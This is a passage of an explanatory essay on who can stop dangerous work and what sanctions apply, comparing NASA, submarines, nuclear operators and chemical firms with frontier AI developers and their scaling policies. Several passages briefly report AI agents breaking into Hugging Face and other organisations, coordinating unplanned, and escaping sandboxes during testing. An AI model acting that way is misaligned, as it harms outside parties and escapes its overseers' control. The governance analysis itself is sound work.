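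NASA officials told the board that any employee could stop an operation "at the mere glimmer of a problem", but the board found that safety staff had hardly spoken in the relevant meetings. The shuttle programme bought its safety services from NASA's centres, so the people who checked the programme also depended on it for their jobs. One official at the Johnson Space Center acted for the centre, the programme and headquarters at once, and was expected to independently assess his own work.

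The programme could also waive its own rules. Its critical items list included 4,222 items whose failure would destroy the shuttle and kill the crew, and about three-quarters of these had waivers. More than a third of those waivers had not been reviewed in ten years. "The programme should not be deciding its own margins," board member Stephen Turcotte said, as Warwick reported for FlightGlobal.

The engineers who wanted pictures had estimated the damage with a computer model, but the foam was about 400 times larger than the objects the model was designed for. Managers wanted proof of danger before they would ask for the pictures that could have supplied it. The board wrote that "NASA inverted this burden of proof." Some engineers resorted to working after hours to simulate a landing with burst tyres.

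NASA had already tried to make its safety staff independent. After the Challenger disaster of 1986, a presidential commission recommended a safety office with direct authority across the agency. NASA created the office, but didn't give it that authority or change who funded most safety staff. Congress's auditors raised the funding problem in 1990. In 2002 a task force proposed giving an independent safety team one of three "keys" needed to approve a launch. The Columbia board wanted to go further, with a separately funded engineering authority that would control requirements and waivers and verify that each shuttle was ready. According to SpaceNews, the board's chairman, Harold Gehman, did not want to rely on managers to step in once the usual cost and schedule pressures returned.

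The comparison with SUBSAFE has limits. The board chose examples with good records and compared them with an agency that had just had a disaster, so it could not tell how many equally independent safety offices had failed. Submarines had also made thousands of patrols by 2003, while the shuttle had flown 113 times.

SUBSAFE's history complicates the argument for independence. A review in the mid-1980s found that past success had made people complacent and that some had begun to treat standards as goals. The safety office became an independent organisation only in September 1985. SUBSAFE had by then gone 22 years without losing a certified submarine, so the office's independence cannot explain the early record. The insistence on evidence, which dates from the beginning, may have mattered more. The annual training, in which staff watch a film about the Thresher and listen to a recording of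 a submarine's hull collapsing, may also have mattered more.

### Teaching junior staff to object

In December 1978 a United Airlines captain circled near Portland, Oregon, while he dealt with a fault in the landing gear. The other two crew members mentioned that fuel was running low but didn't insist. The aircraft ran out and crashed, killing ten people.

Airlines responded with crew resource management, which trains junior crew to challenge captains and captains to listen. A co-pilot learns to move from an observation ("we have fifteen minutes of fuel") to a demand ("we have to land now"). Many airlines also have a rule that either pilot can call off a landing and the other must comply, so the co-pilot doesn't have to persuade the captain first.

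Hospitals took up the training in the 1990s and 2000s. Thomas (2006), in *Aviation Safety Methods*, doubted that it would transfer easily. Everyone in a cockpit is a pilot, but the most junior person in an operating theatre may be a medical student, and it is less obvious when a student's challenge to a surgeon would help. Thomas expected the training to work best where a small team does one urgent task, as in surgery or resuscitation. He also found it hard to imagine a one-day course permanently changing how people behave.

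Later results broadly fit his expectations. A randomised trial in 15 American maternity units, published in 2007, found that team training did not significantly change how often mothers and babies were harmed. A programme for operating theatres in American veterans' hospitals had better results. Its staff spent two months preparing with each hospital, ran a day of training and then coached the team for a year. Surgical deaths fell by 18% in the 74 hospitals that took part and by 7% in 34 that had not yet started. But the hospitals weren't assigned at random, and the programme also introduced briefings and checklists.

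Even good training doesn't give anyone the power to stop the work. The nurses in Ontario knew that their surgeons were rushing the checklist but could not make them slow down.

### Can any organisation be safe enough?

Researchers disagree about how much good organisation can do to make a hazardous technology safe. High-reliability theory grew out of studies of air traffic control, aircraft carriers and a nuclear power plant, where staff ran dangerous systems with very few accidents. They paid close attention to small failures, and in a crisis whoever knew most made the decision, regardless of rank. On this view, other organisations can learn to do the same.

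Charles Perrow, a sociologist, was much more pessimistic. He developed normal accident theory after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, and set it out in *Normal Accidents* (1984). His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. In some systems the parts interact in ways that neither designers nor operators can foresee.
2. In some of these, one failure leads to the next so fast that nobody has time to work out what is happening.
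3. Surprises call for people on the spot who are free to improvise, but speed calls for strict rules from the centre. No organisation can fully provide both.
4. Serious accidents in such systems are therefore rare but inevitable.

High-reliability theorists dispute the third step, saying that good organisations switch between central control and local judgement as the situation demands. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board agreed that the best ones can, and used high-reliability theory to describe the culture NASA needed. It also accepted Perrow's warning that extra safeguards can make a system more complex and create new ways for it to fail.

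The dispute is hard to settle because each side can explain away contrary evidence. When a reliable organisation has an accident, its admirers can say it had stopped being reliable, and until it has one, Perrow's followers can say the accident is still to come. By 2003, the US Navy had run reactors for more than 5,500 reactor-years without an accident. That is a very good record, but it is still statistically compatible with a rate of up to about one accident per 1,800 reactor-years, or one every 18 years in a fleet of 100 reactors.

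If high-reliability theory is right, an AI developer should let anyone who sees a problem interrupt the work, as aircraft carriers do. If Perrow is right, somebody also needs the power to stop the company from building or running a particular system at all. Perrow thought that society should abandon nuclear power.

AI development has features of both kinds. Unlike a pilot in mid-flight, a developer can stop safely, save a half-trained model and resume training a month later, though the delay costs money. Agents already at work are closer to Perrow's description. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, for example, had coordinated in a way that nobody had planned. A further difficulty, according to *High Reliability Orgs, and AI Companies*, is that the classic high-reliability organisations repeat much the same task and soon find out when they have got it wrong, whereas researchers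 often don't.

### Who can say no at an AI developer

Anthropic's published rules are the most detailed on this point. Under the version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that took effect in February 2026, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decide together whether a risk assessment is good enough and whether the company can go ahead. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees own no shares in the company and help choose its directors. The board and the trust must approve a risk report in advance only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that rivals would create much of the risk anyway. Since April, Anthropic has also let the trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers.

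The Responsible Scaling Officer therefore has real formal power. But in October 2024 the company gave the job to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder who was also its chief science officer. SUBSAFE would not let the person in charge of building submarines approve exceptions to the safety rules. Kaplan may well use the power conscientiously, but the arrangement resembles one at the Johnson Space Center that worried the Columbia board, in which one official had to assess his own activities.

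Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's leaders decide whether to proceed, on the advice of an internal safety group. The board can reverse their decision, and OpenAI has said that the board's safety committee can delay a release. The company was rewriting the framework in August 2026. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework refers decisions to "corporate governance" bodies, so outsiders cannot tell who could stop the work.

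None of the three companies seems to have published a case in which safety staff blocked a training run or release that executives wanted. The closest case is a delay that executives chose themselves. In July 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, postponed a model that anyone would be able to download, saying the company needed more time for safety tests. OpenAI released it about three weeks later. In 2024, however, the *Washington Post* reported that OpenAI had compressed safety testing of its GPT-4o model into a week to meet a launch date, and had sent out invitations to the launch party before testing began. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but admitted that the launch had been stressful for its teams. Safety staff may well have blocked work without the public hearing of it, since a company would have little reason to publicize this. But staff who had never seen a veto succeed would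 have little reason to expect that theirs would, and OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October is unlikely to have encouraged them.

Anthropic handles the burden of proof better than the shuttle programme did. Since 2024, its policy has expected staff to make a positive argument for safety, so a worried engineer does not have to prove danger. The policy is weak on what happens when that argument fails. In February 2026, the company argued in a risk report that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research. METR, which saw some of the confidential evidence, concluded in *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that the report did not adequately support this. The Navy stops certification when evidence is missing. Anthropic's outside reviewers can publish their disagreement, but the policy gives them no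 power to hold up a model.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

From 2023 Anthropic's policy contained something closer to a SUBSAFE rule. As GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains, the company had committed itself to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger. It would do so whatever its competitors did. The February rewrite removed that promise and replaced it with commitments that depend on other companies:

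| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model, and clearly no rival will soon have one | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that the risk of catastrophe is contained, or until it loses its lead |
| Every rival with such a model can make a strong argument for safety | Delay as needed until it matches their precautions |
| A close rival has weak precautions | No commitment to delay |

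The promise is weakest in a close race with a careless competitor, which is when production pressure is likely to be strongest. After readers noticed this, Anthropic added a clarification in April that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit. Safety staff can cite that clarification when they argue for a pause, but they can't use it to force one.

Anthropic gave several reasons for the change. If one careful company stopped while the others carried on, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. The thresholds had also proved vague. Anthropic's models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it was hard to argue that the risk was low, but it couldn't show from them that the risk was high either. One company alone may be unable to provide some of the planned protections, such as security against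 the most capable government hackers. The political climate had also turned against regulation. According to Semafor, an executive told *TIME* that unilateral promises made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely thought it had broken a promise, and that some concluded that no AI developer's safety commitments were worth anything. Many now expected Anthropic to make some effort on safety, but none that would seriously interfere with its business. They asked why any other developer would bind itself if Anthropic wouldn't.

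In its main argument, Anthropic points to a real difference between itself and the Navy. When the Navy restricted how deep submarines could dive, the order covered every submarine it had. An AI developer that stops leaves its rivals free to continue, so stopping may achieve less and could even do harm. Anthropic also changed the rule openly, before the most demanding requirements applied.

But every developer in the race can make the same argument, including the careless ones. Under the old rule, a safety officer only had to show that the protections weren't ready. Now the officer must also show that Anthropic is clearly ahead or that its rivals are being careful, and the company admits that it will often lack the information to judge. The promise may have been unwise as a policy for the world, but removing it took away the safety staff's strongest argument for a delay.

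In June, Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic would support a pause if several leading developers in several countries stopped under the same conditions. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic who writes a newsletter on AI, describes a statement signed by about 1,337 people, including senior staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately slowing automated AI research. The signatories who work at these companies presumably doubt that their employers will slow down alone.

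### A threshold met nine days before a flotation

One of Anthropic's thresholds covers AI that speeds up AI research, which could make every other danger arrive sooner. A developer reaches it when AI doubles the pace at which AI capabilities improve. In early November 2026, as it prepared to sell shares to the public, Anthropic warned in its prospectus that it "may imminently meet" this threshold.

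METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's help with research probably explained most of the acceleration. Anthropic had removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers move faster. In its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold, months before the company said so.

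Anthropic announced on 10 November that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) notes that the company had written the day before that it did not think its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner says the two documents are compatible because the later one relied on Anthropic's overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Still, the company was interpreting its own threshold, much as the shuttle programme had set its own margins.

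The announcement did not oblige Anthropic to stop anything. For this threshold, the February policy lists more ambitious security research, thorough logging of AI development, closer study of how the company's models behave, and risk reports with outside review. These measures could be valuable, but Anthropic can do all of them while training the next model. It would have to delay if it also had clear evidence that no rival would soon catch up, and Anthropic itself would decide whether it had that evidence.

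Anthropic's shares began trading nine days later. The Associated Press reported that the flotation was the largest on record and valued the company at roughly $1.75 trillion by the end of the first day. At that price, a delay that took 1% off the shares would cost their owners about $17.5 billion. *D* in the mate's calculation has therefore become very large, and anyone can look it up within minutes of an announcement. Employees of AI developers often hold shares too, so those who ask for a delay may be asking their colleagues and themselves to lose money.

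The listing has some advantages for safety. Anthropic disclosed in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, and a misleading statement in such a filing can have legal consequences. It is also a public benefit corporation, which lets its directors weigh its stated mission against profit. They may therefore accept a costly delay, but they are not required to. It's too early to say how the listing has affected decisions, since the shares have traded for less than three weeks.

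As of December 2026, AI developers meet the stop-authority condition mainly on paper. Anthropic and OpenAI have people or committees with the formal power to refuse, and Google DeepMind has internal bodies that must approve. But executives who answer for commercial results make most of the decisions, and there is no good public evidence that safety staff have ever forced an expensive delay. Unless a government orders a halt, rivals will also keep working when one developer stops, which makes every stop harder to justify.

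A developer could narrow the gap without promising to pause indefinitely. It could appoint a safety officer who has no research or product duties, owns no shares in the company, and can be dismissed only by the trustees or independent directors. That officer could have the right to hold any release for a fixed period, such as 30 days, without having to prove that the model was dangerous. A short hold would disrupt the company less than an open-ended one, so a smaller suspicion would be enough to justify it. The company could publish how often the officer used the power and whether anyone overruled the decision, so that outsiders could ask why if the power went unused for two years.

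## Does neglecting safety cost the organisation anything?

Suppose an AI developer gave a safety officer the right to hold a release for 30 days, and the chief executive released a model despite a hold. If nothing went wrong, the company would gain a month and face no penalty. A sanction is a penalty for neglecting safety, whether or not anyone got hurt. It may be a fine, a higher insurance premium or the loss of a licence, and sometimes the people in charge lose their jobs.

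Industries that want to regulate themselves often point to their shared fate, meaning that one firm's accident damages all of them. After a plane crash, for example, passengers may avoid every airline. Each firm then has a reason to care about the others' safety, but also a reason to leave the spending on safety to them.

### Ten ferry companies

Imagine ten ferry companies on the same strait, each of which could spend £1 million a year on lashing down lorries properly. Each company's spending would prevent £3 million a year in expected losses, mainly from passengers who would give up on ferries after an accident on any of them. If the losses fall equally on all ten, a company gets back only £300,000 of the £1 million it spends:

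gain to each company if all ten spend = 10 × £0.3m − £1m = £2.0m

gain to a company that skips while nine spend = 9 × £0.3m = £2.7m

Each company would rather skip lashing while the others do it, and if they all reason this way, nobody lashes the lorries. Economists call this free-riding. Skipping stops being profitable once a company that does it can expect to lose more than £700,000 in penalties. Real accidents usually hurt the company responsible more than its rivals, so the temptation to skip is weaker than in this example. It is strongest where other people bear most of the harm.

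### Grades in a private room

In December 1979, nine months after the accident at Three Mile Island, American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to set and police standards for all of them. Rees's history of the change, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), is aptly titled, because each operator depended on the others to run their plants safely.

The presidential commission on the Deepwater Horizon disaster later studied INPO as a possible model for the oil industry. Its chapter *Changing Business as Usual* (2011) describes INPO's inspections. Every two years a team of about 20 examined each of the country's 66 nuclear sites. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for up to two years, and the rest came from other operators for that inspection. They studied the plant's data for two weeks, spent two weeks on site, then took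 a week or two to write and review their report. They watched crews handle emergencies in a simulator and, when the timing allowed, start up or shut down the real reactor. INPO discouraged box-ticking and did not write its reports as checklists.

INPO graded each site from 1, the best, to 5. The public never saw the grades, but once a year INPO's president took the 26 chief executives into a private room and revealed every site's grade. An executive whose plant got a 4 had to explain it on the spot. A 5 would trigger a shutdown, but INPO had not given one since the late 1980s. At dinner, the president congratulated only the plants with a 1.

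Poor grades cost operators money as well as embarrassing them. The operators' mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, looked at the grades at INPO's offices and charged plants with better grades less. An operator that left INPO would have had to show the insurer that it had equivalent oversight, and would probably have lost its cover. No operator ever left. INPO also told the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) about serious problems at particular plants, and the NRC could close those plants.

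INPO's criticism and an order from the regulator, the NRC, together removed the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. From December 1984, INPO's inspectors reported pervasive problems there, including workers asleep on the job. The owner's response didn't satisfy them, so they came back more often and wrote more severe letters. This peer pressure alone failed to fix the plant for more than two years, and in 1987 the NRC ordered it to shut. When the owner proposed a restart plan, an industry panel convened by INPO condemned the plan, and several top executives lost their jobs.

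The commission credits INPO with helping to reduce emergency shutdowns and cut the industry's rate of radiation accidents to about a sixth of its 1980s level. INPO's effect is hard to separate from that of federal regulation, which also tightened after Three Mile Island, and there is no comparison group because every operator joined.

### Davis-Besse

In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking boric acid had eaten a pineapple-sized hole into the lid of the reactor vessel. The acid had gone through about 15 centimetres of steel, leaving only a stainless-steel lining roughly a centimetre thick to hold in water at about 150 times atmospheric pressure. The leak had gone on for years, and INPO and the NRC had both inspected the plant during that time without finding the hole.

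In late 2001, NRC staff were worried about cracks in reactors of this type and wanted Davis-Besse to shut for an inspection by the end of December. The owner, FirstEnergy, asked for more time, and the NRC let the plant run until mid-February. The NRC's inspector general later concluded that the agency had done so largely to spare the company the cost of an early shutdown. A regulator may hesitate to impose a very expensive sanction when it only suspects a problem.

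FirstEnergy's neglect eventually left the plant idle for two years, at a cost of about $600 million. The company also paid a $5.45 million fine to the NRC and $28 million to resolve a criminal case over misleading the regulator. But these costs came only after the discovery. In the 1990s, a manager deciding whether to clean and inspect the lid would have weighed a definite cost that year against a penalty that might never come. INPO's grades couldn't change that calculation, because a grade reflects only what the inspectors notice.

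### Responsible Care

In December 1984, gas from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Americans' opinion of the chemical industry was already falling. The share with a favourable view dropped from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990, and polls found that most people didn't distinguish one chemical company from another. The companies' fates were therefore linked, much like those of the nuclear operators. In 1989 the industry's American trade association adopted a programme called Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership.

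The programme had six codes with more than 100 management practices, such as planning for emergencies and reducing waste. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) points out that the codes specified practices but not results. Each company set its own targets, and could in principle have met the requirement to reduce waste by using less office paper. Companies assessed their own progress and their chief executives signed the results, but no outsider had to check them. The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes but had never done so. One of its board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". This was partly because antitrust law often restricts how far competitors can punish one another.

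King and Lenox tested whether the programme worked anyway. They used a federal register of toxic emissions that covered 3,606 chemical plants and about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. A pound of arsenic does far more harm than a pound of rubbing alcohol, so they weighted each chemical by the size of spill that requires an emergency response:

weighted emissions = sum, over all chemicals, of (pounds released ÷ spill limit in pounds)

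Suppose a plant releases 10 pounds of a chemical with a limit of 1 pound, and 5,000 pounds of another with a limit of 5,000. Its score is 10/1 + 5,000/5,000 = 11. If it halves its release of the milder chemical, its total emissions fall by about half, but its score falls by less than 5%. King and Lenox then compared each plant's score with the score they would expect for its size and type of business.

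The firms that joined tended to be bigger and better known, and to pollute more than others in the same line of business. After 1990 they improved more slowly than non-members. The difference was no longer statistically significant in a model with fixed effects, which compares each firm with itself over time to remove lasting differences between firms. This test was weak because it relied on the few firms that joined or left during the period. King and Lenox were therefore cautious about claiming that Responsible Care made its members worse, but more confident that it hadn't made them improve faster.

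The whole industry's weighted emissions fell by nearly 50%, so a before-and-after comparison would have made the programme look very successful. Improvement sped up after 1990, but mainly among non-members. King and Lenox suggest the programme may have helped by drawing critics' attention to the firms outside it.

A later study had more data and accounted better for the differences between firms that joined and firms that didn't. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, followed 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. They looked for factors that would make a firm more likely to join without directly affecting the plant they were measuring. An earlier draft, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, gives the example of Dow Chemical. If local pressure forces Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey, membership becomes cheaper for the whole company, but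 its plant in Louisiana has no new reason to pollute less. The method works only if the two plants don't share what they learn about reducing pollution.

They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with equivalent plants, while pollution across the sample was falling by about 4% a year. The draft, which covered fewer plants, had found no average change in pollution intensity, and increases of 7% to 9% only in some versions of the analysis. The size of the increase is therefore uncertain, but neither the draft nor the later version found that membership reduced pollution on average.

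In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013), the same two economists found a quite different result for accidents. Their main estimate was that membership prevented about 3 accidents a year per 100 plants, a 69% reduction. A second method also showed a reduction, but less than a quarter as large. A likely explanation is that an explosion wrecks the company's own plant and injures its own workers, whereas most of the harm from routine emissions falls on the neighbours. If so, companies made much more use of what they learned from one another where neglect already harmed the company itself.

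Responsible Care required independent certification of all participants from 2005, 16 years after the programme began, according to *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*.

### Why the oil industry couldn't simply copy INPO

The Deepwater Horizon commission wanted oil and gas companies to set up their own safety institute, but it saw several obstacles to copying INPO. Nuclear plants stay in one place, use a few known designs and operate under detailed public regulation, whereas drilling moves to new places and depths with new equipment. The companies range from global giants to small independents, and an inspector on loan from a rival might learn valuable secrets. Executives would also want assurance that working together on safety would not expose them to antitrust claims.

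The commission insisted that an institute be separate from the American Petroleum Institute, which was the obvious host because it already wrote many of the industry's standards. The American Petroleum Institute was also the industry's main lobbyist and had resisted rules that would have made drilling safer. One industry representative told the commission that its standards had come to reflect the "lowest common denominator". In 2011 the industry set up a Center for Offshore Safety, but put it inside the American Petroleum Institute.

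The commission didn't regard the industry's divisions as a permanent obstacle, since nuclear operators had also kept to themselves before Three Mile Island. It noted that from 2004 to 2009, deaths per hour worked offshore were more than four times higher in American waters than in European ones, even though many of the same companies worked in both. The wells and workforces differed, so regulation may not explain the whole gap. Still, the inherent dangers of drilling are unlikely to explain such a large difference.

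James Ellis, a retired admiral who ran INPO until 2012, explains in *Self-Regulation in the US Commercial Nuclear Power Industry* (2015) why other industries find INPO so hard to copy. Medicine, oil refining and oil exploration had all considered the idea. Ellis describes a single crisis that threatened every nuclear operator, a strong leader in William Lee of Duke Power, and an ultimatum that made membership compulsory. The operators also found it easy to be open with one another, because they were regional utilities that competed little and used essentially the same technology.

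As a former head of INPO, Ellis is hardly neutral about how well it works, but he has no obvious reason to exaggerate how hard it is to copy. His explanation is discouraging for AI:

| | Nuclear operators after 1979 | Frontier AI developers in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Shared crisis | Three Mile Island put the whole industry in doubt | Agents have broken into outside organisations, but the industry's survival is not in doubt |
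| Competition | Little, between regional utilities | Intense, and many customers can switch quickly |
| Technology | Essentially identical | Similar in outline, with closely guarded details |
| Secrets | None that mattered | Model weights, training methods, security weaknesses |
| Membership | Compulsory in practice | Voluntary |

### The Frontier Model Forum

The Frontier Model Forum, through which developers share warnings about threats and vulnerabilities, is the nearest thing AI has to INPO. By 2024 it had six members, all American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. It has no publicly known inspectors or grades, and it hasn't announced any expulsions. There is no public evidence that a member would face consequences for ignoring a warning from the others. In this respect the forum is much closer to the early Responsible Care than to INPO.

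Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025), in *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, are more hopeful. They draw eight lessons from aviation and nuclear power, and argue that voluntary industry groups can use companies' own expertise without overburdening them. INPO did this, but it also had an insurer that read its grades and a regulator that could close a plant, and the forum has neither.

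Voluntary promises to governments have had the same weakness. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks by the following February, and four more signed later, but none agreed to a penalty for failing to do so. METR counted twelve published frameworks in 2025, so about eight of the twenty companies had apparently not kept their promise.

AI developers may also be less exposed to each other's failures than nuclear operators were. When one company's model causes a scandal, a rival may gain its customers. Competition could therefore reward safety if customers can tell which companies are careful. King and Lenox warn that membership of an industry scheme can work as a "smoke screen", because it makes careful and careless firms look alike. INPO's grades did distinguish good operators from bad ones, but only the people present when the grades were announced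 heard them.

### Liability and insurance

Courts can impose sanctions too. Someone harmed by an AI system can already sue its developer under ordinary negligence law, and lawsuits can be expensive. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a case over pirated books. But the plaintiffs in that case could point to specific copies of their books. The victim of a cyberattack would have to show that a model helped the attackers, that the developer had been careless, and that the attack would otherwise have failed.

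California considered making AI developers' liability clearer through Senate Bill 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. The transparency bills that followed in California and New York departed from its liability provision, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). Winshell (2025) reports in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that lobbying by technology companies further weakened California's transparency bill before it became law.

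Even a perfect court would have trouble with the largest harms, because a company can't lose more than it has:

owners' expected loss = chance of disaster × the smaller of (harm done, value of the company)

Suppose a company worth $200 billion runs a 1-in-1,000 risk each year of doing $2 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $2 billion a year, but the owners can lose no more than the company is worth, so their expected loss is only $200 million. Liability alone would therefore give them reason to spend at most a tenth of what the risk would justify on safety.

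Compulsory insurance could cover part of the gap, and insurers could reward care with lower premiums. Malpractice insurers did this for anaesthetists, and the nuclear operators' insurer did it using INPO's grades. But insurers set prices from past claims, and there are few for AI disasters. They also rely on most customers not claiming in the same year, and a flaw in one widely used model could cause losses for thousands of them at once. In 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that several American insurers had asked regulators for permission to exclude AI risks from ordinary business policies. A blanket exclusion would apply to careful and careless companies alike, so it wouldn't reward care.

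Political opposition can keep a company's liability far below the damage it causes, as happened in the oil industry. American law capped an offshore operator's liability for most damages at $75 million unless it had been grossly negligent or broken certain rules, while the BP spill cost tens of billions. Congress considered raising the cap to as much as $10 billion, but stalled when smaller companies warned that they couldn't afford the insurance premiums. That objection is weaker in AI, because the leading developers are among the most valuable companies in the world.

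### What a regulator can take away

Since January 2026, developers have also faced fines written specifically for frontier AI:

| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2026, for enforcement |
| Highest fine | $1 million per violation | $3 million for a repeat violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
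| Other powers | Attorney general can sue | State can write detailed rules | Commission can demand documents, test models and restrict access to them |
| Known enforcement by early December 2026 | Lawsuit against OpenAI over its security | None yet | Requests for information, and an investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic |

The American figures come from the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026), and the European figures come from Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026).

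A fine deters neglect only if the fine, multiplied by the chance of being caught, exceeds what the neglect saves. Suppose a developer with $40 billion in annual turnover has a 1-in-20 chance of being caught skipping a safeguard. California's highest fine for a single violation adds $50,000 to the expected cost of skipping it, and the EU's highest fine adds $60 million. If the safeguard would delay a major release by a week, only the European fine is likely to affect the decision. Prosecutors in California may find several violations in one episode, but they would need 1,200 at the highest fine to match the EU's.

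California's vetoed bill would have come nearer. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, its maximum fine was 10% of the cost of the computing power behind a model for a first violation, and 30% for later ones. If the computing cost $500 million, the maximum fines would be $50 million and then $150 million. State senator Scott Wiener wrote both the vetoed bill and the narrower law that replaced it. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Wiener called the choice of the narrower law a mistake. The state's attorney general, who brought the November lawsuit, and a state senator have since introduced a bill to slow AI development with "speed limits", as CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* calls them.

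Europe has the strongest powers but has barely used them. Its AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for companies whose models pose what the law calls systemic risk (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Mills counted more than 30 companies that had received requests by early September (*EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, 2026). In October, Euronews reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations (*EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). It was unclear whether the law covers a model that escapes during testing.

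The European regulator may also struggle to notice violations. *EU AI regulation enters the "substantive enforcement" stage* (Gao, 2026), a Chinese report for the business outlet Yicai, says that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company's blog post. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff in July (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), whereas INPO had about 400 employees for its 66 sites.

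### Bills in Congress

The United States has no federal equivalent. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports that the federal government has opposed state regulation of frontier AI.

Several bills before Congress would penalise companies for neglecting safety. In September 2026, Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner proposed a permanent AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department, with fines of up to $250,000 per violation per day, according to Mills. A violation that continued for a year could cost a company about $91 million. Unlike a single payment, a daily fine also gives a company a reason to fix the problem quickly.

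Senators introduced two earlier bills in September 2025. One, from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would make developers put advanced models through a federal testing programme before release, and fine those that refused at least $1 million a day. The other, from Dick Durbin and Hawley, would treat AI systems as products, so that people could sue over a defective one much as they can over a defective car. All three bills will lapse in early January 2027, when the current Congress ends, unless it passes them first.

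Under these powers, frontier developers only partly meet the sanctions condition. Neglecting safety can now lead to a lawsuit, an investigation or, in Europe, a very large fine. But no regulator is publicly known to have fined a developer under a frontier AI law, and the maximum American fines are small compared with the value of releasing a model early.

### Do mandates breed ritual?

A serious objection to fixing this with tougher rules is that they may raise compliance without improving safety. When Ontario required surgical checklists, hospitals reported nearly perfect compliance, but there was no clear fall in deaths. A law requiring AI developers to run a particular test could have the same result, and developers might keep running the test for the record long after it had stopped providing useful information.

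The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues for starting with mandatory transparency, because AI changes faster than detailed rules can follow. Singer and colleagues see a dilemma: acting early can entrench a useless policy, while waiting can leave people exposed to serious harm. They favour letting companies design their own safety practices while governments check the results. (One contributor to their report has since joined Anthropic, and an adviser has joined OpenAI.)

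However, Ontario's mandate was itself a transparency rule, and transparency helps only if somebody can find out whether the published claim is true.

Companies that write the commitments a regulator enforces also have a reason to promise less, because they can be fined for breaking a promise. A company can replace "we will delay the release" with "we will consider appropriate measures" and still comply fully. Responsible Care let its members set their own targets, and the results for pollution were disappointing. The law therefore needs to set a minimum that companies can't weaken.

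That minimum is harder to satisfy with paperwork if it describes a result that inspectors can test. A rule might require a developer to detect and stop an agent within an hour of it leaving its sandbox, and allow inspectors to stage an escape as a test. The developer could use whatever monitoring it liked and change it every month. INPO's inspectors similarly watched crews deal with a simulated emergency. A rule like this works only for hazards that people understand well enough to stage, so it would do little about a model that hides its aims.

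The rule should also make hiding a failure more expensive than admitting it. Ontario's nurses had an easier time if they ticked "yes" than if they told the truth. Suppose a developer discovers that it has broken a safety rule, and the regulator has a 1-in-5 chance of finding out if the developer keeps quiet. If the fine is $1 million either way, keeping quiet has an expected cost of only $200,000. To make reporting cheaper, the regulator would have to raise the fine for concealed violations above $5 million or cut the fine for self-reported ones below $200,000. It could also improve its chances of finding out. If it caught half of all concealed violations, a fine of just over $2 million for concealment would be enough.

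## Can outsiders check what is done?

A regulator can't catch half of all concealed violations unless its inspectors can find them, and what they find depends partly on how much the company controls the inspection. That control depends on who chooses the inspector, who pays, what the inspector may see, and who decides what gets published.

Suppose the ferry company asks a retired captain to inspect its ships every spring. Head office picks and pays the captain, provides last year's checklists, and receives the report in confidence. The captain may be honest, but passengers can't know that. If the report is too critical, head office can withhold it and hire someone else the next year.

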